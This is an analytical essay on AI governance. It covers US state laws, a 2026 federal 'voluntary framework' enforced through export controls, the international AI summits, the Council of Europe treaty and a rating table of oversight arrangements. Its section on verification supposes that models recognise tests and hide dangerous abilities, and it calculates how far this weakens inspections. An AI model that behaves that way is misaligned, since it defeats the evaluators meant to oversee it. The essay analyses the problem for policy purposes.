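It is too early to judge how well the states enforce these laws. The duties in New York's law haven't begun, and California's emergency services office doesn't have to publish its first annual summary of incident reports until 2027. The federal government may also challenge the laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to fight state AI laws in court.

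### A voluntary framework with force behind it

The federal government's approach looked much weaker on paper. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. As signed, it contained no penalties and required nothing of companies.

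Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but it removed both models from public access until July 1. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. A broad release followed only after Axios reported in July that the administration had approved it.

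Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article. Conner made the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress. No single step created such a system, but after seeing what happened to Anthropic, other companies could hardly treat a government request as optional. The Center is a progressive think tank that often criticizes Trump, but Conner concedes in the longer article that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

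The order's text also misled in the opposite direction by making the process look more careful than it was. Agencies were to build a classified benchmark of what models could do in cyberattacks, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praised this as a sturdy foundation for reviewing models. A reader could reasonably have expected the government to test a model before restricting it. But the action against Anthropic apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way around a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action "entirely arbitrary" because it wasn't based on formal testing or agreed thresholds.

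The legal basis is uncertain too. Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop any permit system not authorized by statute, and an essay for the Harvard Law Review finds export-control law poorly suited to restricting access to models. However, a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may decide not to sue.

The administration completed the framework in August but has refused to publish it, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers or whether the government treats companies equally. The government has shown that it can stop a release but has not promised to stop the next dangerous one. If it let a favored company release a similar model, nobody could show that it had broken a rule.

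### What have governments promised one another?

Governments have held four main AI summits since 2023, and none has produced a binding limit on AI. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU recognized that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed to study the risks together and meet again.

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went a little further, saying they would work on shared thresholds for severe risks. They aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Dozens of countries, including those two, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, but it relied on voluntary initiatives and focused more on spreading the benefits of AI.

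Like the Vienna Convention on ozone, the Bletchley Declaration set no limits. Governments followed Vienna with a protocol on schedule, but the AI summits missed their equivalent date in Paris and moved on to other subjects. As a result, the summit series, which began as a reasonable first step, looks increasingly like an empty institution.

Even so, the summits led to some useful work. They produced an international scientific report on AI risks, and the British government set up an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. Rost points out that the institute can't require a company to hand over a model or delay a release. An international network of such institutes, launched in Seoul, has weakened since the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments.

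The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has produced a binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2024. It needed five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council members.

Parties to the treaty must make sure that public authorities respect human rights and democracy when they use AI. They have more freedom with private companies, where they can either apply the treaty's rules or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". They can also exempt activities that protect national security. Governments report on their own progress within two years and periodically after that. They meet to discuss the results, but the treaty has no penalties.

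Unlike an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, an amendment to the Council of Europe's convention needs every party's acceptance, so one government can block it. The convention is legally stronger than the summit declarations, but it requires governments to do little about the most dangerous models, which private companies develop.

### Rating AI governance on six dimensions

Rost, who runs a research group on the governance of advanced AI, offers a different way to compare these arrangements. The April 2026 paper takes six requirements from political theory and applies them to six cases:

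- Legitimacy: the public receives reasons it could reasonably accept.
- Accountability: an outside body can see what happened, demand an explanation and impose consequences.
- Corrigibility: outsiders can correct or stop the AI system.
- Non-domination: people affected by decisions can contest them.
- Subsidiarity: decisions happen at the lowest level that can handle them.
- Resilience: the arrangement can survive the failure of one part.

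Rost answered one question per dimension for each case and rated the result strong, adequate, strained or failing.

| Case | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in criminal sentencing (US) | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| AI medical devices (US) | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
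| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The ratings support the view that laws do better than company promises. They also show that a government can be serious about a danger and still use its power unfairly, which the five indicators miss. The American framework, which is not among Rost's cases, would probably do well on corrigibility because the government can stop a release, but badly on legitimacy and non-domination because the rules are secret.

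These are one person's judgments, and Rost calls the patterns hypotheses for others to test. The paper's larger claim is that governance gets harder as AI systems become more capable than their overseers. Six cases can't establish this, partly because the most capable systems are also governed by the weakest institutions. Nuclear inspections are included only as a comparison, and without them and the voluntary commitments, four cases remain. These have 3, 1, 3 and 4 strained or failing ratings, ordered from the least to the most capable systems, which doesn't show a clear trend.

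At least one rating, the British institute's "failing" on corrigibility, is also questionable. It was given because correction depends mainly on voluntary compliance, but that should be "strained" on Rost's scale, which is the rating the companies get. The EU's ratings date from before the Commission could enforce its rules, so the EU may deserve a higher rating for accountability if the investigations go ahead.

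### Why AI is harder to monitor than ozone

Several features that made the Montreal Protocol work are hard to copy for AI. The Protocol's limits weight each chemical by how much ozone it can destroy, but there is no agreed unit for the harm an AI model could do.

California's AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. These thresholds are precise, but they measure the computing used to train a model rather than how dangerous it is. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, after two years a company could match a model at California's threshold with a quarter of the computing. The law would not cover that model, even though legislators meant to include it. The EU's threshold has the advantage that the European Commission can update it without a new law, while California's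 officials can only recommend changes to legislators.

Delays do more harm in AI governance because the technology changes so quickly. CFCs were the same chemicals in 1990 as in 1987, but an AI company may release several new models while a standards committee finishes one document. The EU gained enforcement powers over models two years after its law entered into force. The American government acted in ten days, but without rules that anyone could check.

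Verification may be the hardest part. Scientists could detect the illegal CFC-11 without the factories' permission. Rost similarly notes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium. Testing an AI model can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule one out, and some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a test finds the ability 60 percent of the time when it is there. If the model passes, the chance falls to 29 percent. But if the model recognizes 80 percent of tests and hides the ability each time, the test finds it only 12 percent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance only to 47 percent, so an inspector could do everything the law requires and learn almost nothing about whether the model has the ability.

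As with biological weapons, this partly excuses the lack of verification. But inspectors can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, how it protects its models from theft and whether it reported its incidents, so a government has a much weaker excuse for leaving out those checks.

### How the laws and declarations compare

| Instrument | Backloaded? | Vague? | Verification or enforcement missing? | Cheap to promise? | Can a review force a change? |
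|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Slightly: a year of duties without enforcement | Partly: broad duties, but the Commission and courts can interpret them | No, though the Commission has not yet fined anyone | No: companies risk fines and withdrawal | Partly: the Commission can update some thresholds |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Partly: 12 to 16 months late, but due before the 2029 elections | Partly: standards are still missing | Partly: many national authorities were late | No: compliance is expensive | Partly: legislators have both tightened and loosened the Act |
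| California's SB 53 | No | Partly: exact deadlines, but companies write their own frameworks | Partly: small fines and no routine inspections | Mostly: leading companies already published frameworks | No: officials can only recommend changes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Slightly: duties start in 2027 | Partly: as in California | Partly: a dedicated office, but small fines | Mostly: as in California | No: changes need a new law |
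| US voluntary framework | No: the government acted within days | Unknown: the text is secret | Not for companies, but nobody checks the government | Yes: the government can drop it at any time | Unknown |
| Summit declarations | No burden to delay | Yes | Both | Yes | No: Paris produced no risk thresholds |
| Council of Europe convention | No | Mostly: wide choice of measures | Mostly: governments report on themselves | Mostly: few duties for private developers | No: every party must accept an amendment |

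The EU's rules for general-purpose models come closest to a genuine commitment, and the summit declarations look most like a shadow solution. The American framework is the most open to dispute. Its defenders could fairly say that no other government in the table has made a company withdraw its most advanced models, and that results matter more than published rules. Their case would be stronger if the administration published the framework and then applied it to a company whose leaders are on good terms with the president.
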